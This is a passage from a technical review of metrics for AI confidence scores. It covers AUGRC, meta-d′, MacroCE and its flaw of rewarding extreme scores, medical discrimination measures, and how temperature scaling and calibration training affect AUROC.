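
Traub and colleagues trace the problem to selective risk, whose denominator is the number of accepted predictions. That is the right figure for a patient whose prediction the system has already accepted at a fixed threshold. To judge the system as a whole, they divide by all N predictions instead. This "generalized risk" is the share of all cases that end as accepted errors, and the area under its curve is AUGRC. With accuracy written as a, it has a simple formula:

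$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

The first term is the risk added by poor ranking, and the second is the risk that remains even with perfect ranking. Raising either AUROC or accuracy while holding the other fixed always improves AUGRC. For scorer B, AUGRC is 7/24 × 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.15, so accepted errors make up 15% of all cases, averaged over every level of coverage.

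| Scorer | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| B | 0.71 | 0.271 | 0.150 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.113 | 0.080 |

All three measures rank A, B and C in the same order, but they can rank real systems differently. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets. On CIFAR-10, one method had higher accuracy and ranked its predictions better than another, but had a worse AURC. It made 446 errors, and a few of the most confident ones were mostly responsible for this. Those images were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC was partly measuring mistakes in the dataset.

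The criticism is persuasive for general comparisons between methods, but weaker for a person who will accept only the few most confident answers. In the example with four errors, the second scorer's top four answers are all correct, while the first scorer's top answer is wrong. The second scorer is therefore better for that person, and AURC ranks it higher. Traub and colleagues suggest computing AUGRC over part of the curve when some levels of coverage are irrelevant, which seems better than relying on AURC's weights to suit the application.

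### Meta-d′ and the effect of accuracy

Both areas reflect accuracy by design. AUROC also tends to rise when the underlying task is easier for the model, even though it appears to measure only the quality of the confidence scores. *How to measure metacognition* gives the extreme case of a person who guesses at random on a two-choice task. Half of the guesses are right by luck, so nothing the person knows can separate them from the wrong ones, and AUROC should be 0.5 however good the person's self-assessment is.

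Signal detection theory describes what happens between guessing and certainty. Suppose a model has to decide whether someone has deleted a "the" from a sentence. The theory assumes that each sentence produces a single number, the evidence, which follows a normal distribution with a higher mean when the word is missing. The model answers "missing" when the evidence exceeds a fixed criterion. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"), and the model's answers are enough to estimate it:

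$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. If the model detects 84% of the missing words and wrongly reports a missing word in 16% of the intact sentences, the two z values are about 1 and −1, so d′ is about 2.

An ideal observer is more confident the further the evidence is from the criterion. When d′ is large, the evidence is far from the criterion for most correct answers and close to it for most errors, so confidence separates the two well. If the criterion is halfway between the means, an ideal observer with d′ = 1 is right 69% of the time and has an AUROC of about 0.66. With d′ = 2, the figures are 84% and about 0.80. Both observers use their evidence perfectly, so the difference in AUROC comes entirely from the difficulty of the task.

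Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Because it has the same units as d′, researchers can divide it by d′ to get the M-ratio, meta-d′/d′. If a model has d′ = 2 but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only as well as an ideal observer's would at d′ = 1, the M-ratio is 0.5. An M-ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings use all the information behind the answers. Researchers fit meta-d′ to the full counts of each confidence rating, not to AUROC alone.

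Servajean and Servajean (2026) argue in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* that researchers should use this method for AI systems whenever they can. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three tasks, which were to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, whether it comes from speech or writing, and whether it is missing a "the". The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5 on 20,000 sentences for the first task and 10,000 for each of the others. Their M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so all three models left some information unused.

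Across models and tasks, AUROC closely followed d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9. For both GPT-5 and DeepSeek's model, AUROC differed significantly between tasks but the M-ratio did not. Mistral's model had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC on speech and writing than DeepSeek's had on positive and negative sentences. When Servajean and Servajean compared different models on the same task, however, AUROC led to much the same conclusions as the M-ratio. The M-ratio's correction for d′ therefore matters most for comparisons between tasks, or between models of very different ability.

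Someone deciding whether to accept a model's answer benefits from DeepSeek's higher AUROC whether it comes from good self-assessment or from an easy task. The M-ratio is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether the confidence scores could be improved without improving the model.

*Metacognitive sensitivity* (Lee, Pruitt and colleagues, 2025) suggests that users might find the M-ratio easier to interpret because its optimal value is 1. But a model with an M-ratio of 1 can still be close to guessing, and its confidence is then almost useless for choosing between answers.

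Meta-d′ also depends on strong assumptions. The standard version assumes a choice between two options, with normally distributed evidence of equal variance for both. It assumes that confidence draws on the same evidence as the answer. If more information arrives after the answer, the M-ratio can exceed 1. Servajean and Servajean acknowledge recent findings that the M-ratio is not fully independent of task performance or of a general tendency towards high or low confidence.

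Most questions that people ask language models have more than two possible answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) says that meta-d′ applies only to two-choice tasks. Servajean and Servajean note that researchers can relabel open-ended answers as "correct" and "incorrect", but warn that this may break the assumptions behind meta-d′. They also mention a simpler correction, which divides the observed AUROC by the AUROC that signal detection theory predicts for the same d′. For a model with d′ = 2 and an AUROC of 0.66, that ratio would be about 0.66/0.80, or 0.83. For open-ended questions, it seems safer to report AUROC and accuracy side by side.

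### Thresholds and ties

Even when scores rank answers well, a person can't choose a threshold from AUROC alone. Scorer C has an AUROC of 1, and any threshold between 0.85 and 0.99 separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones. If someone halved all of C's scores, AUROC would still be 1, but a person who kept using a threshold of 0.9 would reject every answer.

Choosing the threshold is a separate step that needs labelled examples. *When should we trust the annotation?* uses an algorithm that sets the threshold from the highest error rate the user will tolerate, with an allowance for chance. The threshold is then tested on new data to see whether the error rate stays within that limit and how many predictions the system can still accept. Jaeger and colleagues observe that research on detecting errors often neglects the choice of threshold.

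The best threshold also depends on how serious each error is, but a ranking of right and wrong answers counts a wrong drug dose the same as a misspelt name. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have identical risk-coverage curves while one makes more serious errors with high confidence, and that the system with the better AURC can even be the less useful one once the severity of errors is included. AUROC has the same limitation.

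A confidence score with few levels can rank predictions only coarsely. Cacioli built a four-level score from two yes-or-no choices: whether the model would keep its answer or withdraw it, and whether it would bet on it. Among the 14 models whose confidence passed his validity checks, those that kept more of their answers tended to have lower AUROC (rank correlation −0.80). He attributes this to the scale, on which scores vary little when a model keeps nearly every answer.

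Ties can keep AUROC low even when a model withdraws only wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, withdraws two of the ten wrong ones and keeps the rest. Its AUROC is only 0.6, because 80% of the pairs of one correct and one wrong answer are ties. We can't tell from this score alone whether the model lacked information about the other eight errors or had no way to express it.

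Agreement between repeated answers is coarse for a similar reason. With two samples, the share that matches the chosen answer can only be 0.5 or 1. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, found that going from two samples to eight raised the AUROC of agreement on mathematics from about 0.71 to 0.79. Some of that gain may come from less noise in the estimate rather than from the larger number of possible scores.

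Ties can also arise from computer arithmetic. When a network is very confident, its softmax values can be so close to 1 that the computer rounds them to exactly 1, which erases their order. Jaeger and colleagues found that this affected 82% of one image classifier's scores on CIFAR-10 at the usual 32-bit precision. Recomputing the scores at 64 bits raised AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95 without changing the network or its predictions.

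## MacroCE, a measure of the gap between right and wrong answers

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is 1 if every correct answer scores 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.85, and still 1 if they score 0.9 and 0.1. Someone who doesn't know how the model uses its scale would find the second set of scores much easier to act on. Si and colleagues point out that research on selective prediction also ignores the scale of the scores, because abstention works as long as correct predictions score higher than wrong ones. They proposed macro-average calibration error (MacroCE) to measure whether correct answers get high confidence and wrong answers get low confidence.

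### From ICE to MacroCE

MacroCE builds on a simpler measure, instance-level calibration error (ICE). With y and p as in the Brier score, ICE is the average absolute difference between outcome and confidence:

$$\text{ICE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |y_i - p_i|$$

ICE has no bins in which errors can cancel out, so it fell much less than ECE after temperature scaling on HotpotQA. In the ten-question example, ICE is 0.48 for scorer A, 0.40 for B and 0.346 for C.

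However, wrong answers barely affect ICE when they are rare. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 answers right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.99. Its ICE is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.059, which looks excellent, although nobody could use the identical scores to pick out the five wrong answers. ECE is only 0.04. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) also warns that ECE can be deceptively low when accuracy is high and confidence is uniformly high. Si and colleagues argue that rare errors can still seriously harm people who trust the wrong answers.

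MacroCE therefore averages the correct and the wrong answers separately and gives the two averages equal weight. With N₊ correct answers and N₋ wrong ones,

$$\text{MacroCE} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{\text{correct}}(1-p_i) + \frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{\text{wrong}}p_i\right].$$

In the example with 95 correct answers, MacroCE is ½ × (0.01 + 0.99) = 0.5. Assigning confidence 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one gives a MacroCE of 0, and doing the reverse gives 1.

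Si and colleagues also wanted a measure that stays stable when accuracy changes. They re-sampled their system's predictions so that 10%, 50% or 90% were correct. Without any correction to the confidence scores, ECE was 0.700, 0.342 and 0.080, so the same system looked badly or well calibrated depending on the share of correct predictions. MacroCE barely changed, at 0.443, 0.445 and 0.453.

MacroCE is stable under this kind of re-sampling because it depends only on the average confidence of the correct answers and the average confidence of the wrong ones. Re-sampling changes how many answers are in each group but leaves those averages about the same. AUROC is stable here too. MacroCE can change, however, when the questions are new. Si and colleagues trained their system on questions from Google searches, where it had an accuracy of 33% and a MacroCE of 0.436. On SQuAD, a set of questions that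 paid workers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs, its accuracy fell to 12%, but its MacroCE improved to 0.395.

### MacroCE and the mean confidence gap

Write p̄₊ for the average confidence on correct answers and p̄₋ for the average on wrong ones. The first average in the MacroCE formula is 1 − p̄₊ and the second is p̄₋, so

$$\text{MacroCE} = \frac{1 - (\bar p_+ - \bar p_-)}{2} = \frac{1 - \text{mean confidence gap}}{2}.$$

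MacroCE is thus half of one minus the mean confidence gap. Any constant score, whether 0.1, 0.6 or 0.99, has a gap of zero and so a MacroCE of 0.5. When Si and colleagues gave every test prediction a confidence equal to the system's accuracy on development data, MacroCE was exactly 0.5 on every test set.

MacroCE doesn't measure calibration, despite its name. Scorer A is perfectly calibrated but has a MacroCE of 0.5. Adding the same amount to every score can make a model badly overconfident without changing its MacroCE, as long as the scores stay between 0 and 1.

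MacroCE isn't quite a measure of discrimination either. Scorers B and C have mean confidence gaps of 0.167 and 0.14, which give them MacroCE values of 0.417 and 0.43. Lower is better, so C scores slightly worse than B despite its perfect AUROC.

This order is defensible because B's scores, unlike C's, would lead a person who takes them at face value to doubt half of the answers. But MacroCE doesn't measure very well how useful scores are when taken at face value. Subtracting 0.42 from each of C's scores gives 0.57 for correct answers and 0.43 for wrong ones. A person who accepts anything above 0.5 would now make no errors, but MacroCE is still 0.43.

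A MacroCE close to 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret. Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, tested six open-weight language models on sentences with a gendered pronoun to fill in, and counted a model's choice as correct if it matched the pronoun that human annotators considered stereotypical. Across the models and three sets of sentences, ECE ranged from 0.076 to 0.429, while MacroCE stayed between 0.442 and 0.493. Those MacroCE values correspond to mean confidence gaps of 0.116 to 0.014. When the gaps are that small, MacroCE alone can't show whether the scores hardly separate correct choices from incorrect ones or rank them well on a compressed scale, as C's do.

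Sabir and colleagues object that measures computed answer by answer are noisier than binned ones. This seems right for small test sets with few errors, but the noise comes from the small number of errors, not the lack of bins. If 100 answers include ten errors, those ten determine half of MacroCE. If their confidence scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of their average is 0.2/√10, or about 0.06, which adds about 0.03 to MacroCE's error. That is more than half the difference between the best and worst values in the study, although its test sets were much larger than 100 sentences.

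Sabir and colleagues also adapted the idea of equal weights in Gender-ECE, which computes ECE separately for predictions of male and female pronouns and averages the two. For Falcon3-7B on one set of sentences, ECE was 0.081 for male pronouns and 0.217 for female ones. A user can see which pronoun the model predicted and so knows which ECE applies to a new prediction, but MacroCE groups predictions by whether they are correct, which the user doesn't know.

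### A reward for false certainty

The confidence score that minimizes MacroCE is usually not the true chance that the answer is correct. This follows from the formula, though Si and colleagues don't derive it.

Suppose that answer i has a true chance q_i of being correct, and let ā be the base accuracy, which in a large set is close to the average of the q_i. Each answer contributes to the average for correct answers with weight q_i, and to the average for wrong answers with weight 1 − q_i. The expected gap is then approximately

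$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i\left(\frac{q_i}{\bar a} - \frac{1-q_i}{1-\bar a}\right) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i\,\frac{q_i-\bar a}{\bar a(1-\bar a)}.$$

Each confidence p_i is simply multiplied by a number that is positive when q_i is above ā and negative when it is below. Raising p_i therefore always helps in the first case and always hurts in the second. Expected MacroCE is lowest when every answer with a better than average chance of being correct gets a confidence of 1, and every other answer gets 0. (An answer whose chance is exactly average can have any confidence.)

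Si and colleagues' system was right on about 35% of the Google search questions. To minimise MacroCE at that accuracy, an answer with a 40% chance of being correct should get a confidence of 1, even though it is probably wrong. At a base accuracy of 90%, an answer with an 85% chance of being correct should get 0. Extreme scores also minimise ICE, but the cutoff between 0 and 1 is always a 50% chance of being correct.

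Scorer B is calibrated and has two confidence values, 0.8 and 0.4, on either side of the base accuracy of 0.6. Rounding them to 1 and 0 adds no information, and AUROC stays at 0.71 because the order of the answers doesn't change. But the average confidence is now 4/6 on correct answers and 1/4 on wrong ones, so MacroCE falls from 0.417 to 0.292. ECE rises from 0 to 0.3, because answers with confidence 1 are right only 80% of the time and those with confidence 0 are right 40% of the time. The Brier score worsens from 0.20 to 0.30.

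MacroCE is therefore not a proper scoring rule, since reporting the true chances can give a worse expected value than exaggerating them. This is a serious fault if MacroCE is used as a target for training or tuning. A developer could improve a model's MacroCE considerably by rounding its confidence scores to 0 or 1, and users would then see answers marked as completely certain that are often wrong.

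The effect also appears in Si and colleagues' results. As a simple baseline, they gave a confidence of 1 to the predictions with the highest raw scores and 0 to the rest, choosing the share that got 1 to match the system's accuracy on development data. This lowered MacroCE from 0.448 to 0.364 in the version of the system that picks a passage before choosing an answer, and from 0.445 to 0.415 in the version that compares candidates across all ten passages. The main results table gives 0.532 instead of 0.415, which looks like a copying error, because 0.532 is the average error on correct answers alone. Averaging it with the error on wrong answers, 0.298, gives 0.415. Their proposed method, ConsCal, sets confidence by whether checkpoints saved during training agree. It also had a lower MacroCE when the confidence was always 0 or 1 than when it was the share of checkpoints that agreed.

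Squared error, which Si and colleagues rejected because it favours middling scores, would have been less extreme. Suppose they had squared the errors but kept the equal weights. The best confidence for an answer with a 40% chance, at a base accuracy of 35%, would then be

$$\frac{0.40/0.35}{0.40/0.35 + 0.60/0.65} \approx 0.55.$$

This is still not 0.40, because giving equal weight to correct and wrong answers has the same effect as assuming that half the answers are correct. But it is much closer to 0.40 than 1 is, and answers with different chances of being correct would keep different scores. The absolute error, rather than the equal weighting, therefore pushes every score to 0 or 1.

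They acknowledge in the paper's limitations that some applications may need middling scores to express uncertainty, whereas MacroCE favors extreme ones. The derivation suggests a stronger caveat, because whether an answer should get a 1 or a 0 depends on how the model does on the other questions. An answer with a 40% chance of being correct should get a 1 in a hard test set and a 0 in an easy one.

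### The same gap in medical statistics

Medical statisticians have long used the mean confidence gap to evaluate models that predict disease. They take the average predicted risk among patients who have the disease and subtract the average among those who don't. *Coefficients of Determination in Logistic Regression Models* (Tjur, 2009) proposed this difference as the "coefficient of discrimination". Others call it the discrimination slope or the Yates slope.

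Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reviewed 32 measures and checked whether the correct probabilities give each one its best expected value. A measure is strictly proper if only the correct probabilities do this, as with the Brier score. It is semi-proper if other probabilities can match them but not beat them. AUROC is semi-proper because dividing every probability by 100 leaves it unchanged. A measure is improper if wrong probabilities can do better than the correct ones. They classify the discrimination slope as improper, along with the average absolute difference between prediction and outcome, which is the same as ICE. They advise against using improper measures.

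Tjur's work also helps to explain what goes wrong. As an article by Statistical Horizons reports, he showed that his coefficient is the average of two measures of fit based on squared residuals. For confidence scores, this becomes

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-\bar a)^2}{\bar a(1-\bar a)} + \left(1-\frac{\text{Brier score}}{\bar a(1-\bar a)}\right)\right].$$

The term on the right, the Brier term, compares the Brier score with that of a constant forecast, so it gets worse when scores are falsely certain. The term on the left, the spread term, measures only how far the scores lie from the base accuracy, regardless of which answers are correct. The gap is the average of the two terms. For scorer B, both terms are 0.167, and so is the gap. Rounding lowers the Brier term to −0.25 but raises the spread term to 1.083, so the gap rises to 0.417 even though the scores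 are less accurate.

This fault has misled people in practice. Researchers often use the integrated discrimination improvement (IDI) to judge whether a new biomarker, such as a blood measurement, improves a risk model. The IDI is the slope of the new model minus that of the old one (Cook, 2018, *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*). Hilden and Gerds (2014), in *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers*, found that the IDI can make poorly calibrated models look better. In their simulations, it could even show an improvement over the model that had generated the data, even though no new measurement had been added. They report that nobody can inflate AUROC or the Brier score this way.

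Cook qualifies this by describing the IDI as asymptotically proper, because in large samples it is equivalent to a rescaled Brier score. She also notes that misleading improvements often occur when models are poorly calibrated. The two views are consistent because, in a calibrated model, the two terms in Tjur's average are equal and the gap is Murphy's resolution term divided by his uncertainty term, which for scorer B is 0.04/0.24 = 0.167. The equivalence fails in an uncalibrated model, where the terms can differ greatly.

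One remedy is to calibrate the scores before comparing their gaps, which Cook mentions as a suggestion for judging a single biomarker. Correcting C's scores to 1 and 0 lowers its MacroCE from 0.43 to 0, while A and B stay at 0.5 and 0.417, so the order now agrees with AUROC. Calibration also removes the false certainty from the rounded version of B by turning its scores back into 0.8 and 0.4. It requires enough labelled data to estimate each group's accuracy.

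### Alternatives that penalise overconfidence

*Evaluating System Responses Based On Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Sakai, 2024) starts from the same two averages as MacroCE but combines them differently. Sakai wanted a measure that always gets worse when confidence in a correct answer falls or confidence in a wrong answer rises. ECE doesn't always do this. In one of his examples, a system gets seven of nine questions right. Raising its confidence in one of the errors from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers ECE from 0.178 to 0.156, because the other answers in that bin were underconfident and the change brings the bin's average confidence closer to its accuracy.

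MacroCE passes the test, but this is no reason to prefer it to the Brier score, which also passes when it compares a single confidence with a correct-or-wrong outcome. Sakai's counterexamples to the Brier score concern the version that uses the probabilities of all the classes.

His measure, HMR, is the harmonic mean of p̄₊ and 1 − p̄₋, and higher values are better. The harmonic mean is low when either part is low, so a system can't make up for overconfidence in its errors with high confidence in its correct answers. HMR is 0.57 for scorer B, 0.48 for A and 0.26 for C. Lowering C's scores to 0.57 and 0.43 raises HMR to 0.57, so HMR, unlike MacroCE, improves with a change that would help someone using a threshold of 0.5. But rounding B's scores to 1 and 0 also raises HMR, from 0.57 to 0.71, so HMR rewards false certainty, as MacroCE does.

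Martin-Maroto and colleagues use two separate numbers. One is confidence-weighted accuracy (cwA), the share of all the confidence that goes to correct answers:

$$\text{cwA} = \frac{\sum_i p_i y_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

A constant score makes cwA equal to the base accuracy, and an oracle raises it to 1. In general, cwA exceeds the base accuracy by the covariance of confidence and correctness, divided by the average confidence. The mean confidence gap is the same covariance divided by ā(1 − ā), so cwA and MacroCE are closely related and have similar faults. For example, cwA is 0.667 for scorer B and 0.636 for scorer C, so it also ranks C below B, and rounding B's scores raises B's cwA to 0.8.

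The other number is meant to catch this. The calibrated size ratio (CSR) is their name for the measure described earlier that gives heavy weight to confident errors:

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{wrong}}\frac{1}{1-p_i}$$

They interpret CSR as how many times larger a calibrated dataset would have to be for errors like these to occur by chance. CSR is 1 for both A and B, and 2.67 for C. If B's scores are rounded to 1 and 0, CSR is infinite because one wrong answer has a confidence of 1. If they are rounded to 0.99 and 0.01 instead, CSR is 10.3.

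Their experiments show why cwA needs to be read alongside CSR. They trained classifiers on 15 datasets and corrected the confidence with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from the original score to the observed accuracy. Average cwA rose from 0.876 to 0.884, but the number of datasets where CSR was more than three standard deviations above 1 also rose, from two to ten. If the classifier happens to be right on every labelled example on the top step, the method gives later predictions on that step a confidence of exactly 1, and some of those turn out to be wrong.

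CSR can also miss overconfidence in a small set. If scorer C were calibrated, all four answers at 0.85 would be wrong in only about one set in 2,000. Yet C's CSR of 2.67 is only 0.67 standard deviations above 1 by Martin-Maroto and colleagues' formula. A single error at 0.99 would add 10 to the CSR of a set of ten answers, so scores this high make CSR vary widely even when they are calibrated. Martin-Maroto and colleagues leave open whether CSR and the confidence-weighted measures are enough to evaluate confidence scores fully.

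### Reporting several measures together

| Scorer | ECE | AUROC | MacroCE | Brier score | cwA | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.240 | 0.600 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 0.71 | 0.417 | 0.200 | 0.667 | 1.00 |
| B, rounded to 1 and 0 | 0.300 | 0.71 | 0.292 | 0.300 | 0.800 | ∞ |
| C | 0.346 | 1.00 | 0.430 | 0.289 | 0.636 | 2.67 |

Lower values are better for ECE, MacroCE and the Brier score, and higher values for AUROC and cwA. For CSR the ideal is 1.

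No single column distinguishes all four rows, but ECE and AUROC together do. Scorer A has a perfect ECE but an AUROC of 0.5, while C has a poor ECE and a perfect AUROC. The rounded version of B has the same AUROC as the original and a much worse ECE, so its better MacroCE comes from exaggerated confidence scores. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), a study of reasoning models, also reports both metrics because it treats calibration and error detection as complementary tasks.

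MacroCE is still useful for describing how far apart the scores of correct and wrong answers look to a reader. When a new method lowers it, researchers should also check AUROC and the Brier score. If AUROC hasn't risen, the method may only have stretched the range of scores, and if the Brier score has worsened, the scores have probably become too extreme.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend that medical studies report AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of the value of the resulting decisions, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome. For confidence scores, the last plot would show correct and wrong answers separately, so a reader of C's plot would see where to put a threshold and that a score of 0.85 doesn't mean an 85% chance of being correct.

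## What recalibration does to the separation of right and wrong answers

Temperature scaling can lower the confidence of wrong answers only by lowering the confidence of correct answers too. To see why, divide the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the largest term. The confidence becomes

$$\hat q = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\neq \text{top}} e^{-(z_{\text{top}}-z_k)/T}}$$

where z_top is the largest raw score and each z_top − z_k is the top class's lead over another class. A lead is never negative, so raising T increases the sum and lowers the confidence. T is the same for every prediction, so all the scores fall together or rise together. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is correct.

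### Two classes, and more than two

With two classes, confidence depends only on the lead of the higher logit over the lower one. A prediction with a larger lead has higher confidence at every temperature, so changing the temperature cannot change AUROC. It can still change the gap in mean confidence between correct and wrong answers. Suppose every correct answer has a lead of 5 and every wrong answer has a lead of 3.

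| T | Confidence, correct answers | Confidence, wrong answers | Mean confidence gap | MacroCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.953 | 0.041 | 0.480 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.841 | 0.731 | 0.110 | 0.445 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.622 | 0.574 | 0.048 | 0.476 | 1 |

Every confidence approaches 1 at very low temperatures and 0.5 at very high ones, so the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers shrinks toward zero at both extremes. A well-chosen temperature can widen the gap a little, which makes the scores easier to read but does not improve the ranking.

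With three or more classes, changing the temperature T can slightly change how answers rank by confidence. At T = 1, an answer with raw scores 6, 4 and −20 has confidence 0.88, and one with raw scores 6, 3 and 3 has confidence 0.91. At T = 2 the values are 0.73 and 0.69, so the first answer now ranks higher. The first answer has one class two points behind the top score, and the second has two classes three points behind. At low temperatures, the class closest to the top matters most. As T rises, the other classes count for more, until the ranking depends on the top class's lead over the average of all the raw scores.

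A temperature above 1 can also restore the order of confidence scores lost to rounding, but only if the raw scores are still available. Jaeger and colleagues found this problem in an image classifier whose softmax values rounded to exactly 1.

When a language model states its confidence as a number p, it gives no raw scores to divide, so the nearest equivalent is to divide the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by the temperature T. This never changes the order of two scores, and it can't separate answers that have the same score. For example, GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the questions where it stated 95% confidence. A temperature of about 1.7 turns 0.95 into 0.85, which matches the group's accuracy, but the wrong answers in the group still have the same score as the right ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 79% of the time when it stated 100% confidence, and no temperature can correct that score, because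 the log-odds of 1 are infinite and stay infinite after division.

### Temperature scaling in a question-answering system

Si and colleagues showed in 2022 that ECE can improve a lot while the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers hardly changes. Their system uses a retriever to find ten Wikipedia passages and a reader built on BERT, a language model from 2018, to pick the answer. They fitted the temperature on held-out questions from Natural Questions, the set of Google searches used for training, then tested it on that dataset and on three unfamiliar ones. The table gives their results for the version that compares candidates across all ten passages.

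| Questions | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | MacroCE before | MacroCE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.329 | 0.271 | 0.040 | 0.436 | 0.425 |
| HotpotQA | 0.249 | 0.410 | 0.125 | 0.457 | 0.455 |
| TriviaQA | 0.336 | 0.254 | 0.064 | 0.451 | 0.443 |
| SQuAD | 0.124 | 0.417 | 0.124 | 0.395 | 0.397 |

In the version that picks a passage first, ECE fell even further on Natural Questions, from 0.482 to 0.027, but MacroCE got slightly worse on all four datasets.

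In Si and colleagues' second set of results for Natural Questions, where accuracy was 35%, temperature scaling lowered the average confidence on wrong answers from 0.617 to 0.311. But it also lowered the average on correct answers from 0.728 to 0.460, so the gap between the two grew only from 0.111 to 0.149. When they tried a range of temperatures, higher values steadily increased the calibration error on correct answers and reduced it on wrong ones. MacroCE stayed nearly level, while ECE changed a great deal.

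One example is the question of who sang "You'll Be a Woman Soon" in the film *Pulp Fiction*. The system answered Neil Diamond, who first sang the song, instead of the band Urge Overkill, whose version is in the film. Its confidence was 0.93 before scaling and 0.58 after. The scaled score is still above the average for correct answers, even though it looks suitably low.

On HotpotQA, scaling moved nearly all the scores into the range from 0.1 to 0.5, so a person who accepts only answers above 0.5 would accept almost none. Giving every answer the same score, the system's accuracy on development data, produced a lower ECE than temperature scaling on both Natural Questions (0.020 against 0.047) and HotpotQA (0.113 against 0.137). In the version that picks a passage first, the constant score had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on Natural Questions but a higher ECE on HotpotQA, where its value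 of 0.36 was too far from the true accuracy of 0.23.

A fitted temperature also depends on the model's accuracy on the data used to fit it. Si and colleagues resampled their predictions so that 90% of the development set was correct, which gave T = 0.47 and an ECE of 0.072. On a test set where only 10% were correct, the same temperature gave an ECE of 0.805. When they instead fitted the temperature at 10% accuracy, they got T = 10, and ECE rose from 0.122 to 0.639 at 90% accuracy. MacroCE stayed between 0.466 and 0.475 throughout.

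No choice of temperature could have kept the scores calibrated after such a change. If the proportions of right and wrong answers change but the distribution of scores within each group stays the same, the odds of being correct at each score are multiplied by a constant. Going from 90% to 10% accuracy divides them by 81, so an answer with a calibrated confidence of 0.95 should now have 0.19. This correction subtracts the same amount from all the log-odds, whereas temperature scaling divides them. The ranking needs no correction, because answers with higher scores are still more likely to be right.

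In Si and colleagues' experiment, temperature scaling left the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers almost unchanged. They conclude from MacroCE that scaling does not help users tell right answers from wrong ones. But a small gap doesn't rule out a good ranking, and they report no AUROC, which would measure the ranking, so the experiment does not show that the scores were useless for choosing among answers. In a small test with people, those who saw the scaled scores judged answers somewhat better than those who saw the raw ones.

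They make the same claim about three other methods, but the evidence is more mixed. A separate classifier that predicts correctness from features such as answer length raised ECE on Natural Questions from 0.304 to 0.523. A second BERT model, trained to re-rank the candidate answers, raised ECE to 0.586 but lowered MacroCE from 0.445 to 0.410, a larger improvement than temperature scaling's. This improvement disappeared on HotpotQA. Label smoothing, which changes how the reader model is trained, had little effect on either measure.

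### Image classifiers trained to be calibrated

In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested whether calibrated confidence makes it easier to detect an image classifier's mistakes, a task they call failure prediction. They trained several kinds of network three times each on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, held out a tenth of the training images to fit temperatures, and measured AUROC and AURC on the test images.

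Temperature scaling made the ranking slightly worse in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, the 2024 follow-up by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues. AUROC fell in all six combinations of network and dataset, by between 0.002 and 0.018, with the largest fall from 0.929 to 0.911. Even fitting the temperature on the test images themselves, which gives the method an unfair advantage, raised AUROC by less than 0.003. Temperature scaling can make these small changes in order because there are more than two classes. AUROC likely fell because an image classifier usually errs by confusing two similar classes. The gap between the top two classes' scores is therefore the best sign of whether a prediction is correct, and a higher temperature gives that gap less weight.

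Methods that act during training can do more damage:

- Label smoothing changes the training target. Instead of probability 1 for the right class, the network aims for something like 0.9, with the rest spread over the other classes.
- Mixup trains the network on blends of two pictures, with the labels blended in the same proportion.
- Focal loss gives less weight to pictures that the network already classifies with high confidence.

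All three are known to reduce overconfidence. For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, ECE fell from 0.041 to 0.030 with mixup and to 0.016 with focal loss. The next table shows how they affect the ranking. Its last row gives the results for the remedy Zhu and colleagues propose, which trains the network to find "flat minima".

| Training method | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AURC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AURC, CIFAR-100 |
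|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.908 | 0.0099 | 0.850 | 0.094 |
| Mixup | 0.869 | 0.0151 | 0.840 | 0.095 |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 0.0245 | 0.829 | 0.111 |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 0.0107 | 0.842 | 0.097 |
| Flat minima | 0.938 | 0.0056 | 0.872 | 0.070 |

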